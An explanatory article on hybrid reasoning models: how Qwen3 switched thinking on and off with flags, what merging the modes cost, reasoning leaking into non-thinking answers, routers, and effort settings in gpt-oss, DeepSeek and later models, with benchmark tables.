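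In the non-thinking examples, responses started with an empty reasoning block, an opening and a closing marker with nothing between them. A developer can therefore enforce non-thinking mode by inserting this block at the start of the response, so that the model begins writing after the reasoning has ended. Some thinking examples had no flag, which made thinking the default. Longer conversations contained several flags in random places, and the model learned to obey the latest one.

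The merged model could also reason within a chosen length limit. When its reasoning reaches the limit, the program stops it and inserts an instruction to answer now because time is short. The team had not trained the model on interrupted reasoning, but the model could still answer, and its scores rose smoothly as the limit increased.

### What merging the modes cost

The team tested the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages. AIME is an American mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA tests advanced science and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The tool-use test is the team's own.

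| Test | Thinking, before merging | Thinking, after merging | Thinking, final model | Non-thinking, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.3 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 54.6 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Tool use | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 86.5 |

The switch worked well. In conversations with randomly inserted flags, the model scored 88.7 after merging and 98.9 after the final stage. But its thinking mode got slightly worse at the hardest mathematics and programming. The team suspected that training on a wider range of tasks had weakened its specialised abilities, and accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

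The drop on AIME is 2.4 points, or less than one of the 30 problems on average. The later stages added new tasks as well as a second mode, so the results can't show which caused the drop. Fill-in-the-middle training did little or no measured harm to ordinary ability, but the model was still practising the same left-to-right prediction, whereas the two kinds of example here teach it to answer similar questions in very different ways.

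Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026), in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,500 hard problems with long reasoning and varied the number of school problems with short solutions from 375 to 6,000. Accuracy on hard problems in thinking mode was 22.4% with the fewest short solutions and 19.9% with the most. The problems with short solutions were also easier, so their difficulty may partly explain the drop. Reordering the examples changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

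### Reasoning in the wrong mode

When the flag turns reasoning off, a model can leave its reasoning block empty and still reason in the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, found this in Qwen3-8B. On AIME problems, it wrote an average of 4,062 tokens in non-thinking mode and 11,395 in thinking mode, compared with 1,729 for an older Qwen model that has no thinking mode. In non-thinking mode it also used words such as "wait" and "hmm", which the older model never did. The two models are from different generations, however, and some visible reasoning is to be expected because the AIME prompt printed in the paper includes an instruction to reason step by step.

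A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 80,000 examples of one kind, of the other kind, or of both. The results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, were:

| Training examples | Mode tested | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only with reasoning | Thinking | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Both kinds | Thinking | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
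| Only without reasoning | Non-thinking | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| Both kinds | Non-thinking | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |

The thinking mode was almost unaffected, even though the mixed model had trained on only about 44,000 examples with reasoning. In the non-thinking mode, reasoning still appeared in the answers, which were seven times as long as those of the model trained only on short answers. The reasoning made the answers more accurate, but a user who turns it off to save time would still have to wait for it.

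Wang and colleagues found four changes to the training data or its order that reduce the leak: more data, a larger share of short answers, different questions for the two modes, and training on reasoning before mixing in short answers. Together these cut the average non-thinking answer on MATH500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens and the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy held up in both modes. Qwen3 already trained on reasoning first, so that change isn't enough by itself.

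### Separate models

In July 2025 the Qwen team gave up the switch. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, it said that it would train separate instruct models, which answer directly, and thinking models "so we can get the best quality possible", after talking with its users. The new thinking model has the same number of parameters as the earlier hybrid, 235 billion, and did much better in Qwen's tests:

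| Test | Hybrid in thinking mode | Separate thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| GPQA | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 55.7 | 74.1 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 87.8 |

These gains are far larger than the losses during merging, so separation is unlikely to explain most of them. The team had spent another three months improving the model's reasoning, and the new version also reasons for longer.

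*From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, an essay by a member of the team at the time, describes the data as the hard part of merging. Users of an instruct model want short, correctly formatted and cheap answers, while a thinking model should use many tokens to explore a difficult problem. Without carefully selected data, the reasoning becomes bloated and the direct answers less reliable. The essay says the team "did not get everything right" in balancing these aims. Many business customers also wanted only cheap, direct answers for large batches of work, so they had little use for a switch.

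### What the alternatives cost

Separate weights remove the conflict between the modes, but each model needs its own training, testing and updates, and storing two models takes more memory. The software developer Simon Willison listed the files of the new 235-billion-parameter instruct model at 438 GB, or 220 GB in a compressed format. A company that offers both modes also needs a thinking model of the same size. The Qwen team originally merged the modes partly to reduce this expense.

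Switching between two models in the middle of a conversation also takes extra computation, because the second model can't use the keys and values that the first has stored and has to process the whole conversation again. A single model can avoid this if the flag is in the newest message, as in Qwen3. If the flag is at the start of the prompt, the model has to recompute everything after it when the flag changes.

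A third option is a router, a program that chooses a model for each request. Cao and colleagues cite OpenAI's work as an example of switching between models for simple and complex questions. With a router, users don't have to choose a model themselves, but the router sometimes picks the wrong one. Suppose 20% of requests are hard, a thinking model uses 10,000 tokens per request and an instruct model uses 1,000. Sending everything to the thinking model uses 10,000 tokens per request, while a perfect router would reduce the average to 2,800. If the router misjudges one request in ten of each kind, the average is 3,340, and 2% of all requests are hard ones sent to the instruct model.

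Developers also have to retest the router whenever one of the models changes. The router doesn't need separate weights, because it could set the reasoning flag on a single model instead. The Qwen team had hoped to go further and have the model itself determine how much reasoning a question needs.

### Effort levels in gpt-oss

OpenAI's two open models of August 2025 have a scale instead of a switch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system message, part of the chat template, selects low, medium or high effort. The results without tools were:

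| Test | Larger model: low | Medium | High | Smaller model: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% |
| GPQA | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| MMLU | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 80.4% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

One line of text raised the larger model's score by 42 points on AIME but by only 4 on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. The smaller model at high effort scored higher on AIME than the larger one at medium effort, so the effort setting can matter more than model size.

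OpenAI published the lengths for each level only as a graph. On most tasks, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the length, so each further gain requires multiplying the number of tokens. The smaller model used an average of more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem, apparently at high effort. Reasoning is far shorter on easier questions. *BiasTrace* (2026) reports that the larger model, answering questions designed to reveal social bias, averaged 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort. The median at low effort was zero, so that setting often turned reasoning off.

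### Teaching a model what effort means

OpenAI's model card has little detail on how the levels were trained. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar method more fully. A line at the start of the system prompt gives the effort level as a number from 1 to 100. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each problem at several effort levels, and each token it generates lowers the reward. This penalty falls exponentially as the requested effort rises. Training compares answers only with others at the same effort level, so that a long answer at high effort isn't judged against a short one at low effort.

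An example with invented numbers shows how this gives the line its meaning. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A short attempt takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time, while a long one takes 5,000 and succeeds 80%.

| Requested effort | Penalty per 1,000 tokens | Average reward, short attempt | Average reward, long attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

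Training therefore favours the short attempt when the prompt requests low effort and the long one when it requests high effort. The condition is still given as text, with no change to the network's architecture, but the training objective now depends on that text. This goes beyond CTRL's labelling of data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same combination of an effort setting and a length penalty.

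### Settings in late 2026

Qwen has returned to putting both modes in a single model, as Qwen3.5 does. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Qwen3.5 no longer responds to the typed flags, and developers choose the mode through the programming interface. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, lets them turn thinking off or set it to low, medium or extra-high effort.

These settings still reach the model as text in the prompt. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of quick decisions about images, video and other input, turning thinking off in Qwen3.5 produces the same prompt as an empty reasoning block. The thinking prompt for Qwen3.8-27B adds a line that sets the effort, and the one for Google's Gemma 4 adds a thinking flag. When the prompt contained this text but the reasoning block was empty, Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma models scored between 2.0 and 6.4 points lower in accuracy on visual questions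 than with thinking turned off. They generated no reasoning in either case, so the text affected the answers as well as the amount of reasoning.

More reasoning effort doesn't always help. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business data, compares each model's scores at different effort levels. It uses a dash where a model has no separate setting for a level.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
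|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | 25.4 |

OpenAI's models improved with each increase in reasoning effort, while Gemini and Qwen did slightly worse at their highest setting than at medium. The Qwen team also warns that low effort can increase total time and token use, because an agent that reasons too little may make more mistakes and have to try again.

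The steps between effort levels can be very uneven. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, the median output of Anthropic's Claude Opus grew from 5,100 tokens at high effort to 47,000 at extra-high, and most of its improvement came at that step. Developers set the effort for Claude and GPT-6 Astra through an API parameter, which does not show how the setting reaches the model.

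Small models can also have trouble ending their reasoning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 sometimes never produced the marker that closes the reasoning block. The evaluators had to set a 32,000-token limit, after which the software ended the reasoning. They suspected that models of this size had received too little reinforcement learning on their own output, since larger ones stopped much more reliably.

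Qwen's return to a single model suggests that its developers now consider the conflict between the modes manageable. Wang and colleagues' experiments show that better data can reduce the leak. But the model cards for gpt-oss and Qwen3.8-27B don't compare either model with one trained for only one mode, so they don't show how much the switch still reduces quality.
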